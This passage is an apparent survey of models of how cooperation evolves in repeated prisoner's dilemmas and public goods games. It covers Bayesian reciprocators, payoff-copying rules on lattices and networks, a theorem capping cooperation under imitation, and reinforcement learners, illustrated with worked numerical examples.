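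The less reciprocal variant did better than plain Bayesian tit-for-tat at b/c = 2, mainly because it exploited cooperative opponents. In long games at b/c = 10 it no longer did better, because it missed too much valuable mutual cooperation.

Generosity did badly in short games at b/c = 2, where it was stable only against very cooperative opponents. In long games at b/c = 10, it did best against opponents with high p and low q, who reward cooperation and punish defection. Generosity can also increase cooperation without benefiting the generous player. Against an opponent playing (0.5, 0.6), the generous variant produced more mutual cooperation than the plain one, but the opponent also exploited it more often.

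### When defection depletes a resource

Defecting may also damage a shared resource, such as a fishery. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, modelled games in which players' choices change the payoffs available later. They found that repetition and a changing environment together can produce much more cooperation than either does alone.

The 2025 follow-up on Bayesian tit-for-tat uses games of this kind, with a rich state where b/c is 10 and a poor state where it is 2. Defection can send a pair into the poor state, and the study compares three rules for returning to the rich one. The strictest rule requires both players to cooperate. The intermediate rule requires only one cooperator, and under the loosest, the pair returns whatever the players do. The probability of another round is 0.9.

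A reactive strategy now needs a pair (p, q) for each state. There are 16 pure strategies, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted 10 of them under the strictest rule, 8 under the intermediate rule and 9 under the loosest. The paper's figure references swap the last two numbers, but the order given here fits the researchers' conclusion that the Bayesian strategy did better under the loosest rule than under the intermediate one.

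The results also depend on the fixed strategies' first moves. The counts above come from simulations in which every player chooses its first move by coin toss. Other simulations used the usual openings, in which always-defect starts by defecting, and tit-for-tat and always-cooperate start by cooperating. With these openings, no pure strategy could fully displace Bayesian tit-for-tat. But under the strictest rule, the Bayesian update failed against four of the pure strategies because the model assigned some observations a probability of zero.

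The test of whether Bayesian tit-for-tat increases cooperation started with 100 players who always defected. New strategies entered one at a time and spread or died out as players compared payoffs and copied each other. Cooperation was much higher when Bayesian tit-for-tat was among the available strategies, and the population spent more time in the rich state. The effect was largest under the loosest rule. Under the intermediate rule, it was small unless half of all newcomers used Bayesian tit-for-tat.

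However, the researchers left out every strategy that plays tit-for-tat or always-cooperate in the rich state, because they wanted to test the Bayesian strategy against more selfish rivals. All eight remaining rivals defect in the rich state after their partner cooperates, so without Bayesian tit-for-tat, no strategy could sustain mutual cooperation where it was worth most. The experiment shows that a Bayesian learner can rescue a population from selfish strategies, but not whether ordinary tit-for-tat would have done as well or better.

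Under the strictest rule, two of the excluded strategies could also invade Bayesian tit-for-tat. One always cooperates in both states, and the other plays tit-for-tat in the rich state and always cooperates in the poor one. The researchers attribute this to the low payoff that two Bayesian players earn together, since they sometimes defect against each other. They add that always-defect could then invade always-cooperate.

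### Inferring motives instead of responses

A Bayesian player can also try to work out what other people want. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built such a player and called it the Bayesian Reciprocator. In its basic form it considers three types of player. Selfish players care only about their own payoff, altruists care equally about everyone's, and Reciprocators care about others to the extent that they believe those others are Reciprocators too. A Reciprocator chooses the action with the highest value of:

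own payoff + sum over the other players of (their payoff × the belief that they are Reciprocators)

For example, Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. If he is a Reciprocator, he gives when he thinks the probability that Alice is also a Reciprocator is above 1/3. He starts with a probability of 1/2 that she is a Reciprocator, 1/4 that she is selfish and 1/4 that she is altruistic, so he gives at first.

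Suppose Alice moves first and each action has a 2.5% chance of being a random error. A selfish Alice would keep her money, while the other two types would give. If she gives, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to about 66%. If she keeps her money, it falls to about 2%, and he stops giving. Her refusal would lower his belief less if he had just refused to give to her, because she might be retaliating.

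To judge this, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of such beliefs by keeping one record of everything both players saw. Bob assumes that Alice believes what an outside observer would believe from that record.

The Reciprocator played randomly generated games with two or three players, in which one person decides whether to help others and at what cost. In a population of ten that also included selfish players and altruists, Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met for at least three rounds. In nine-round games, they stayed ahead of selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%.

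Reciprocators could also cooperate with people they would never meet again, as long as others watched. When everyone could see every interaction, cooperation survived accidental actions in more than 20% of cases. Misperceptions did more harm, and selfish players took over once the misperception rate reached 7.5%. Observers all see the same accidental action, but a misperception leaves them with different beliefs while they assume that they agree.

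In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator was also tested against well-known fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned a high payoff and otherwise switches. The Reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly all settings. The cooperative fixed strategies failed when error rates exceeded 10%, but the Reciprocator still won at rates of 20–30%. It treats a defection as evidence that may be misleading, so one mistake does little damage once trust is well established.

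The Reciprocator had advantages in these contests that Bayesian tit-for-tat lacked. Its prior covers every type in the tournament, so it only has to recognise which one it is facing. It also starts out fairly trusting and is designed to care about fellow Reciprocators. Two Reciprocators therefore usually begin by cooperating, while two players using Bayesian tit-for-tat decide their first moves by coin toss. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the results did not depend on the exact level of initial trust. Even so, the tournaments cannot separate the benefit of inferring motives from the benefit of caring about some of the other players.

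### What changes in a group

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of either strategy for public goods games. Even in the Reciprocator's three-player games, the person deciding can help one partner without helping the other. But in a public goods game, a player's decision to contribute or withhold helps or hurts everyone.

In the four-player game with 20 tokens and r = 1.6, contributing a token costs a player 0.6 and gives 0.4 to each of the three others. By its formula, a Reciprocator therefore contributes if its beliefs about the others add up to more than 1.5. The starting beliefs of 50% each add up to exactly 1.5, so the Reciprocator is indifferent. In a pair with the same r, a belief above 25% would be enough.

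Suppose the player becomes certain that two of the others are Reciprocators and the third is selfish. The beliefs add up to 2, so the player keeps contributing. If the other two Reciprocators do the same, each of the three earns 24 tokens a round while the free rider earns 44. If instead two of the others are selfish, the beliefs add up to only 1, so the player stops contributing even though one of the others is a Reciprocator.

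Players who match their group's average contribution avoid lasting exploitation, but a single free rider can end cooperation in the whole group. Suppose three members each contribute the average of what the others gave in the last round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start by giving their full endowment, they give 67% of it in the next round, then 44%, and only 9% after six rounds of adjustment. If the population played in pairs instead, the same free rider would end cooperation with only one partner.

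Players often don't know whom to blame. If three others contribute 40 of their 60 tokens, two of them may have given everything and the third nothing, or all three may have given about two thirds. A Bayesian who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart in that round, even though partial contributors might respond to generosity and a committed free rider would not. Showing individual contributions solves this problem, but the player still can't withhold a contribution from the free rider alone.

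In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, Wei and colleagues address a similar difficulty, that each player must respond to several people with different reputations through a single action. Their model gives the group a reputation, which members can use when deciding how to act. A Bayesian version could replace that reputation with a belief about the group, but members would still have to decide how many free riders they will support before they stop contributing.

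## Theory and simulation: copying players who earn more

In the contests between Bayesian learners and fixed strategies, copying determined which strategies spread. Copying can also be the only way players learn. In most models where it is, each player's strategy is either to always contribute or to always free ride, and players switch only by imitating someone else.

The usual update is the Fermi rule. A player who earns π compares payoffs with a player who earns π′ and copies that player's strategy with probability:

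1 / (1 + e^(−(π′ − π)/K))

If both players earn the same, the probability of copying is 0.5, and it rises towards 1 as the other player gets further ahead. K is the noise. When K is close to 0, players copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less. When K is very large, the probability stays close to 0.5 almost regardless of earnings. Some researchers write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, which calls this process pairwise comparison, takes the formula from statistical physics, where K corresponds to temperature. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) describes the rule as standard for public goods games on lattices.

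### Why copying ends cooperation in a well-mixed population

Suppose three members of a group of five contribute one unit each, with r = 4. The pot grows to 12 units, and every member receives 2.4. The free riders earn 2.4, and the contributors earn 1.4 after subtracting their contribution. This gap of 1 would be the same with any other mix of contributors and free riders and any other r, because all members receive the same share and only contributors pay. With K = 0.5, a contributor who compares payoffs with a free rider copies the free rider with probability 0.88, while the probability of a free rider copying a contributor is 0.12.

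If players pair up at random, a contributor looks at a free rider as often as a free rider looks at a contributor. Contributors therefore turn into free riders about 7.4 times as often as free riders turn into contributors. Starting from three contributors, the group has a 98% chance of ending with none. Copying then stops because everyone behaves the same way.

Players may also compare themselves with people outside their own group. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give the average payoff gap when groups of G form at random in a well-mixed population of N, meaning that any player can end up with any other. If contributing costs c, free riders lead by:

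c × (1 − r(N − G) / (G(N − 1)))

When the whole population is one group, N equals G and the gap is c, as in the example. In a population of 100 with groups of five and r = 4, the gap is smaller, at 0.23, because a contributor gets back 0.8 of each unit and a free rider in another group does not share that return. With K = 0.5, contributors then copy free riders with probability 0.61, and free riders copy contributors with probability 0.39.

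Even this small bias is decisive in a large population. Suppose players also switch at random, but so rarely that the population is nearly always all contributors or all free riders. By the formulas of Nguyen and colleagues, it then spends about 10^20 times as long as all free riders than as all contributors.

The gap closes as r rises, disappearing at r = 5.21 in this population of 100 and at r = G in an infinitely large one. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), everybody in a well-mixed population ends up defecting when r is below G and cooperating when r is above it. Copying in a large well-mixed population therefore sustains cooperation only when r is high enough to remove the dilemma.

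### How clusters protect contributors

Cooperation can survive at lower values of r if players have fixed neighbours. In the usual model, players sit on a square lattice, a grid on which each has four neighbours. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on themselves and one on each neighbour. A contributor pays one unit into each group. Players add up their earnings from all five groups and compare the total with a neighbour's.

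The table shows these totals at r = 4 for three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Contributor | Neighbouring free rider |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor among free riders | −1 | 1.6 |
| Straight border between a block of contributors and a block of free riders | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| One free rider among contributors | 13.4 | 16 |

At the straight border, the contributor belongs to one group with five contributors, three groups with four and one group where it is the only contributor. It receives 0.8 from each of the 18 contributions in these groups and contributes 5 units itself, for a net payoff of 9.4. The free rider across the border benefits from only 7 contributions and earns 5.6. Free riders still earn more than contributors within any single group, but this contributor earns more overall because its groups contain more contributors.

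Straight borders favour contributors whenever r is above 2.27, but a single free rider inside a block of contributors out-earns its neighbours unless r is above 8.33. Between these values, clusters of contributors can grow at the edges while free riders spread inside them. Real borders are ragged and keep changing, so researchers have to run simulations to find out which process is stronger.

In *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) report that, for K = 0.5, contributors die out unless r is above 3.74, and free riders die out when r is above 5.49. The two coexist between these values. At r = 4, then, contributors vanish from a large well-mixed population but survive on the lattice. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert studied a similar model and saw isolated colonies of contributors that wandered,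 merged and split just above the critical value for contributors' survival.

### How the critical value depends on noise

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, varied K on lattices with at least 400 players along each side. With groups of five on the square lattice, the critical r fell steadily as K approached 0. Cooperation could therefore survive with less productive contributions when players copied higher earners more reliably.

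When players on the same lattice interacted in pairs, however, contributors did best at an intermediate K, and the critical r rose to G both when noise vanished and when it became very large. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a player's neighbours are connected to one another. On a square lattice, they are not directly connected, but groups of five link them because they all play in the group centred on that player. On a triangular lattice, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours themselves, less noise helped contributors even in pairs.

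The effect of K depends on the size of the payoffs, because the Fermi rule uses only the payoff difference divided by K. Halving all contributions therefore has the same effect as doubling K, as Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cooperation in regular lattices*. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) multiplies payoffs by 0.266, which is equivalent to raising K from 0.5 to about 1.9, and the critical r rises from 3.74 to 4.33.

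The critical value of r also depends on which earnings players compare. Szabó and Hauert counted only earnings from the group centred on each player. They set K at 0.1, added a small cost of switching strategy, and found a critical r of 4.53. Flores and colleagues used the same kind of payoff with almost no noise.

| Payoff that players compare (square lattice, groups of five) | K | Critical r |
|---|---|---|
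| Total from all five groups | 0.5 | 3.74 |
| Total from all five groups, scaled down | equivalent to 1.9 | 4.33 |
| Own group only | 0.1 | 4.53 |
| Own group only | 0.001 | 5 |

More noise raises the critical value in the first two rows and seems to lower it in the last two. This fits the explanation based on shared groups, because counting only one group weakens the links between players who are not neighbours. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, found that noise could also raise or lower the share of contributors, depending on r and on whether players updated all at once or one at a time.

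So 3.74 is a benchmark for one particular model. Flores and colleagues found other patterns on other lattices. With groups of nine and almost no noise, contributors and free riders coexisted when r was between half of G and G. In the same range, contributors died out on the square lattice with groups of five.

### Who gets copied

Under the Fermi rule, a player looks at one randomly chosen neighbour. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues, 2010) compares this with two other copying rules. In unconditional imitation, a player looks at all neighbours and copies the highest earner if that neighbour earns more than the player. Under the Moran rule, a player picks a neighbour with a probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff and always copies them, even if they earn less than the player.

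The simulated players were 13,861 scientists linked by 19,465 papers in condensed-matter physics. In one version, each paper's authors formed a group, with 2.8 members on average. In the other, each scientist formed a group with all of their coauthors, just as lattice models group each player with its neighbours. Cooperation emerged at lower values of r in the groups based on real papers. When contributors paid a fixed cost in every group, unconditional imitation produced the most cooperation and the Moran rule the least. The choice of rule mattered much less with the real groups than with the constructed ones.

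That ranking did not hold everywhere. On artificial networks with groups of three, five or seven, cooperation took over at about r = G under the Fermi and Moran rules. Under unconditional imitation, cooperation in groups of five and seven increased so slowly with r that it might never become universal. The highest earners in such networks tend to belong to many groups, and all their neighbours copy whatever they do.

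Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also gave each contributor a fixed budget to divide among their groups. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation on the artificial networks then took over at about r = 0.2G. For groups of three, this is r = 0.6, at which the group as a whole loses by contributing. Contributing spreads anyway because well-connected contributors put little into each group and collect from many. Their neighbours copy them because their total earnings are large, though this is mostly due to the number of groups they belong to.

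### A ceiling on cooperation

On a lattice, contributors can earn more than free riders because the two play in different groups. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied populations in which everyone plays in the same group, so free riders always earn more. They proved that copying higher earners in these populations cannot raise the long-run average share of contributors above one half, however large r is.

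The theorem covers update rules called purely extrinsic. Under such a rule, a player's chance of switching to an action depends only on payoffs in the current round. Higher payoffs for others who already use that action can only raise the chance, and higher payoffs for anyone else can only lower it. The rule must also have no built-in bias toward either action. The Fermi rule and the Moran process, which is the well-mixed version of the Moran rule, both meet these conditions.

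The theorem also needs these conditions:

- The population is well-mixed and has only two actions, cooperating and defecting.
- Whenever both actions are present, every defector earns more than every cooperator.
- Players occasionally switch at random, a process called mutation, and mutation favours neither action.
- If all payoffs were equal, starting with more cooperators could not make the next step less cooperative.

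The proof compares the real process with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same. Without the defectors' earnings advantage, players are more likely to switch to cooperation and less likely to switch to defection. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" does not change the imaginary process, so on average half of its players choose each action. Foster and colleagues then run both processes from the same starting state with linked random draws. The real process never has a cooperator where the imaginary one has a defector, so its long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half.

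One half is therefore the level of cooperation that players would reach if they ignored payoffs. This assumes that mutation is unbiased. If 90% of random switches were to cooperation and players ignored payoffs, an average of 90% of them would be cooperators, and the argument would no longer cap cooperation at one half.

The ceiling remains even when r is above G. If r rises from 4 to 6 in the group of five with three contributors, contributors earn 2.6 and free riders 3.6. A free rider who started contributing would earn 3.8, so contributing is in everyone's selfish interest. But a player who copies others sees only that free riders earn 1 unit more. Under the Fermi rule, r has no effect on cooperation here because it cancels out of every payoff comparison.

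This is consistent with the tipping point at r = G in large populations, where players mostly compare themselves with people in other groups. Flores and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with randomly drawn groups. Contributors won above r = G if the two players being compared did not have to share a group, but died out even above G if each always belonged to the other's group.

### Looking at one's own payoff instead

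Foster and colleagues compared copying with two rules that ignore other players' payoffs. Under introspection dynamics, players work out what they would have earned in the current round with the other action. The more they would have gained, the more likely they are to switch. Under aspiration dynamics, players have a target payoff, and the further they fall below it, the more likely they are to switch.

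Players in their game could contribute different amounts. Contributing α changes an introspective player's payoff by α(r/G − 1), which is positive only when r is above G. In a group of five with K = 0.5 and no mutation, a player with α = 1 cooperates 40% of the time at r = 4 and 60% at r = 6. With α = 3, the figures are 23% and 77%. Larger contributions therefore move the cooperation rate further from 50% in both directions, but every player cooperates half the time at r = G.

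Aspiration dynamics works best when the target lies between what a defector and a cooperator would earn. If the target is too low, defectors are content and do not switch. If it is too high, everyone is dissatisfied and keeps switching, which brings the cooperation rate back towards one half.

Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run outcome for groups of two to eight players across a wide range of settings. The table shows how often cooperators made up more than half of the population.

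| Update rule | r below G | r above G |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule | 0% | 0% |
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

In simulations with 100 players, introspection still crossed one half at r = G, while aspiration dynamics rose only just above it.

Neither alternative produced a cooperative majority when there was a real dilemma. In populations that mixed introspective players with players who copied by the Moran process, the introspective players even reduced cooperation when r was below G. The theorem shows only that, in a single group, copying can prevent people from cooperating even when each of them would gain by it, which is a narrower result than its title suggests.

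### Copying successful groups

A player who belongs to several groups can also compare the groups' average earnings. At r = 4, a group of five with four contributors earns an average of 2.4 units per member, and one with a single contributor earns 0.6. A player who favours the richer group and then copies a random member will probably copy a contributor, even though free riders earn more than contributors in both groups.

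*When groups attract* uses this idea in a model where players first choose one of their groups and then a member of it. They can favour successful groups at the first step, high earners at the second, or both. For large populations with groups of five, where each player belongs to two groups and any two players share at most one, the model's approximate formulas give the following thresholds.

| What players favour | r above which cooperators are the majority |
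|---|---|
| Successful individuals | 5 |
| Successful groups and individuals | 3.75 |
| Successful groups | 1.67 |

The threshold for copying individuals is the same as in a large well-mixed population. The approximation leaves out the clustering that protects contributors on a lattice, and it assumes that payoffs only weakly influence copying. These thresholds are also not directly comparable with 3.74, because they mark the point above which contributors are a majority, while 3.74 is the point above which some contributors survive.

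Copying successful groups also had the lowest threshold in all 24 real networks the researchers examined. These networks had between 31 and 510 members and included political collaborations and email contacts. In the five political networks, the average threshold was 0.10 times the average group size for copying successful groups, 0.85 times for using both kinds of success and 1.21 times for copying successful individuals.

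In another version, players copied the other person's way of imitating along with their behaviour. Cooperators then tended to favour successful groups, and defectors tended not to. But across 16,469 artificial networks, group-based copying had only a slight lead where it was the most common rule, and elsewhere its share could fall well below a third.

The advantage disappears if the whole population forms one group, because there is no other group to compare it with. Copying a random member of the "best" group then means copying a random member of the population, which leaves cooperators at one half on average. The two rules that favour high earners keep cooperators below one half, as the ceiling theorem would predict. Likewise, participants in an experiment who see only their own group could copy its high earners but cannot learn from a more cooperative group.

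## Theory and simulation: repeating what paid off

A reinforcement learner ignores other people's earnings, as do the introspective players in the model of Foster and colleagues. But introspective players can work out what their other action would have paid, while a reinforcement learner has to try the other action to find out.

Research on public goods games mostly uses two versions of reinforcement learning. The Bush–Mosteller rule, from 1950s psychology, compares each payoff with a standard. Q-learning, from computer science, keeps a score for each action in each situation and can take later rounds into account.

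### The Bush–Mosteller rule

A Bush–Mosteller player has an aspiration level, the payoff they consider good enough. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, turn the difference between payoff and aspiration into a stimulus s:

s = tanh(β × (payoff − aspiration))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and β sets how strongly the player reacts. If p is the probability of the action the player has just taken, it changes to:

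- p + (1 − p) × s if the payoff met the aspiration
- p + p × s if the payoff fell short, which lowers p because s is negative

In the group of five with r = 4, each contributor pays one unit, so a player who contributes along with two others earns 1.4. If that player contributes with probability 0.5, aspires to a payoff of 1 and has β = 1, the stimulus is tanh(0.4) = 0.38, and the probability of contributing again rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. The table shows other cases.

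| Player's action | Others who contribute | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0 | −0.2 | −0.83 | 0.08 |
| Contribute | 2 | 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Contribute | 4 | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Free ride | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.88 |
| Free ride | 2 | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Free ride | 4 | 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Free riding always pays 0.2 more than contributing would have, but a player's payoff depends far more on what the others do. A player who free rides when nobody contributes will probably contribute next time, even though contributing alone would have paid even less.

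Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such players on a lattice, each playing two-player dilemmas with four neighbours. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 0 and the defector earned 5. Cooperation started at 50%, dropped within about 20 rounds and then levelled off. It could not have disappeared, because the model reverses a fifth of all intended choices.

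The aspiration level affected the players' behaviour more than it affected this pattern. With an aspiration below 0, any payoff satisfied them, so they kept repeating their first action. With an aspiration above 2, defectors were usually dissatisfied and kept switching, which held cooperation at about 40%. Players behaved most like people in experiments when their aspiration was between 0 and 1. Defecting then always satisfied them, but cooperating did so only if enough neighbours cooperated.

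### Conditional cooperation without seeing anyone

Ezaki and colleagues also adapted the rule to the standard public goods game with four players and a return of 0.4 per token. Players in this game can give any amount, so the model needs a cutoff above which a contribution counts as cooperation. A satisfied player moves towards giving everything if their contribution was above the cutoff, and towards giving nothing if it was below.

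In one simulation the aspiration was 90% of the endowment, or 18 tokens out of 20. A player who gives nothing earns at least 20 and is always satisfied. A player who gives everything earns 18 or more only if the others give at least 42% on average. Generous players therefore stay generous in generous groups and cut back in stingy ones. Their contributions rise with what the others gave in the previous round, like those of conditional cooperators.

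These players never observe the others' contributions and hold no beliefs about them. An upward slope in experimental data is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian updating, or for any rule that responds to other people's behaviour. The slope appeared for cutoffs between 10% and 40% of the endowment, and it persisted when free riders who never learned made up as much as half the population. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) then compared the model with human play.

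### Q-learning

A Q-learner keeps a table of scores with a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. In most rounds the learner picks the action with the highest score in the current row, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, they choose at random. After the round they update the score of the action they took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the next state)

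The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. Only the current payoff matters when γ = 0, while at γ = 0.9 earning 1 in every round is worth a total of 10.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, use three states, defined by whether contributors among a player's four neighbours outnumber free riders, equal them or are outnumbered. Suppose most neighbours free rode in the last round, and contributing has a score of 4 in that state. The player and two neighbours now contribute, and with r = 4 the player's payoff is 1.4. The next state is a tie, where the best score is 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (1.4 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.19. More than three quarters of the amount added in this step comes from the best score in the next state.

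### Why memory and foresight have to come together

A learner who has only one state cannot tell a cooperative group from a selfish one. Both actions lead back to the same row of the table, so the expected future payoff is the same for each and cancels out when the learner compares them. The choice then depends only on the immediate payoff, which favours free riding. A learner who distinguishes many states but has γ = 0 also compares only immediate payoffs, and free riding pays more in every state.

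*Learning Dynamics in Populations of Actor-Critic Agents* (Barbosa, 2019) confirmed the first case with groups of five and r = 2, where learners without memory learned only to defect. The second case has an exception when slow learners happen to change their behaviour together, because each then sees contributing coincide with high payoffs. This may explain why moderate cooperation survived among short-sighted players who learned slowly in a two-player model described in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*.

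### A gap of 0.2 or a gap of 1

With r = 4 in a group of five, a player who stops contributing gains 1 − r/G = 0.2 whatever the others do, as Foster, Knight and Krapohl prove in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026). But a contributor who compares payoffs with a free rider in the same group sees that the free rider earns 1 more.

The difference affects how fast cooperation should fall. Suppose everyone starts with a 50% chance of contributing and revises their behaviour after each round. The table shows the expected share of contributors after one revision.

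| Rule | What moves the player | Contributors after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying within the group (Fermi rule, K = 0.5) | Visible gap of 1 | 31% |
| Introspection (K = 0.5) | Calculated gain of 0.2 | 40% |
| Bush–Mosteller (aspiration 1, β = 1) | Gain of 0.2 hidden in varying payoffs | 47% |

Copying then continues until almost nobody contributes, while introspective players stay at 40%. The Bush–Mosteller average falls by only 3 percentage points, although a typical player's probability moves up or down by 28 points. The exact figures depend on the players' sensitivity, which K and β measure differently. A copier with a large enough K would also change slowly.

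A reinforcement learner also has trouble detecting the gain. If each of the other four players contributes half the time, their choices make the learner's payoff vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The learner would have to try each action about 130 times to detect a difference of 0.2 at the usual statistical standard. After ten rounds of each action, contributing would still look better to 29% of learners. A copier sees a gap of 1, which this noise doesn't affect.

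The contrast is much weaker in the game experimenters usually run. With four players and r = 1.6, a player gains 0.6 for each token kept, and the others' choices cause less variation. By the same calculation, three rounds of each action are enough to reveal the difference in payoff. Contributions should therefore decline more slowly when r is close to the group size if people learn from their own payoffs, but r should not affect the speed if they copy the higher earners in their own group.

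*Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) reports this accidental cooperation in groups of 2 to 1,000. The players were deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate the scores. With a fixed return per token, cooperation rose with group size and levelled off at about 50%. In large groups, the others' choices affect payoffs so much that the network's errors are too large for it to detect the small gain from free riding.

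Tamura and Morita measure this by how far the score for contributing falls short of the score for free riding when the others choose at random. The shortfall is 80% in a pair with a return of 0.2, but only about 1% in a group of 20 with a return of 0.5, where their learners chose roughly at random. It is also about 1% in the group of five with r = 4. Half the players in such a group contribute because they cannot tell which action scores higher, and better learners would contribute less.

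Barbosa found the opposite effect of group size, with less cooperation in groups of ten than in groups of three. But Barbosa kept r at 2, so the return per token fell from 0.67 to 0.2 as the group grew. Tamura and Morita kept the return constant, so r rose with group size.

### Learning to reciprocate

To cooperate other than by mistake, a learner must discover that contributing now leads to better rounds later. It can discover this only if the others respond to what it does. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) worked out when two learners who remember both players' last moves can settle into this kind of cooperation.

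When exploration is rare, three pairs of strategies can be stable. In the first, both players always defect, which is stable for any discount factor. In the second, both cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated, so one random defection usually ends cooperation. In the third, both play win-stay-lose-shift, cooperating after a round of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

The last pair is stable if the players are patient enough. In the two-player linear game with 20 tokens and r = 1.6, both players earn 32 if they cooperate. A player who defects once earns 36, but then both defect for a round and earn 20 each before cooperating again. The defector gains 4 tokens now and loses 12 in the next round, so win-stay-lose-shift is stable when γ is above 1/3.

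In calculations that averaged out chance events during learning, at most 40–50% of random starting scores led players to win-stay-lose-shift, and only if the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. With chance events included, the figure rose above 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random runs of good and bad payoffs push players out of the other two patterns more easily than out of win-stay-lose-shift.

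This took about a million rounds, or about 100,000 when players stored their experiences and updated in batches. Nobody could learn this way from scratch in a 20-round laboratory session, so the model might describe habits people bring to the laboratory, but not what they learn there.

In a group, the incentive can be even stronger. If five players with r = 4 all used this strategy, a player who defected once would gain 0.2 and lose 3 in the next round, so hardly any patience would be needed. But more players can disturb the pattern. If each chooses at random in 1% of rounds, at least one of the five does so in about 5% of rounds.

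Exploration was the main obstacle to cooperation in Barbosa's simulations. The learners, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, remembered their own last move and what most of the others had done. Cooperation passed 60% only at an exploration rate of 0.00001. Training lasted 20,000 rounds, so most of these learners never made a random move, and much of their cooperation may have been left over from a lucky start.

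Actor-critic learners avoided this problem. An actor-critic learner stores a probability of contributing for each state and adjusts it whenever the outcome is better or worse than predicted. When these learners received their own last move and the exact number of contributors as input, they cooperated almost 80% of the time. They changed strategy about 25 times during training, so they had tried alternatives. The same detailed information did not help the learners that explored at a fixed rate.

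### Learners who watch their neighbours

On a lattice, Q-learners can sustain cooperation at lower values of r than copiers can. Zheng and colleagues placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice with the three states described earlier, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Contributors survived when r was above 3.29, compared with 4.59 under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The advantage is smaller against the benchmark lattice model of copying, which has a threshold of 3.74.

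Among copiers, contributors survive in clusters, and their numbers typically fall at first and then recover as the clusters form. Among Q-learners, by contrast, cooperation stayed near 50% for a while, declined and then settled, with contributors scattered across the lattice.

Zheng and colleagues explain why the decline stops. When most neighbours free ride, a player may face four free riders or three. Contributing loses money against four but makes a profit against three, and it may also lead to a round with more contributors. Far-sighted learners try to avoid being stuck among four free riders, so their score for contributing occasionally overtakes their score for free riding. They free ride most of the time but keep returning to contribution. Cooperation did not emerge when the learning rate was high or the discount factor was low.

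The Q-learners also seemed to take longer to settle than the copiers, which fits the idea that learners need a lot of experience to notice a small gain from free riding. But reinforcement learning does not imply any particular speed. Ezaki and colleagues' Bush–Mosteller players could swing from one habit to another after a single payoff, and their cooperation levelled off after about 20 rounds. The Q-learners changed each score by only a tenth of the gap at a time.

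#### Remembering each group separately

*Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024) gives Q-learners more detailed information. Its players are connected by a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two players. Each link joins a player on a square lattice to their four neighbours, so the groups are the same as in the usual lattice model. But players choose an action for each group separately. The state records what the player did in that group last round and how many of the others contributed. Players learn only from the group centred on themselves.

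As r increased, cooperation jumped twice, first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one. According to the review, contributors and free riders formed a chessboard pattern, which helped cooperation appear at the first jump but held it back at the second. A high discount factor and a low exploration rate also made the first jump easier to reach. In the usual lattice model, a player must treat all five groups alike. When players can respond to each group separately, some of their cooperation may come from that freedom rather than from the learning rule.

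#### Networks, rewards and the option to leave

Network structure matters much less for Bush–Mosteller players. Ezaki and colleagues got nearly the same results on a lattice, on a random network and in isolated groups of five. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) found that a network helped these learners only when b/c was large compared with the number of neighbours.

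Other changes to the game can help Q-learners cooperate. When Zheng and colleagues let players stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1, the threshold fell from 3.29 to 2.02. Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, however, making contributions more productive by raising r reduced cooperation and increased free riding.

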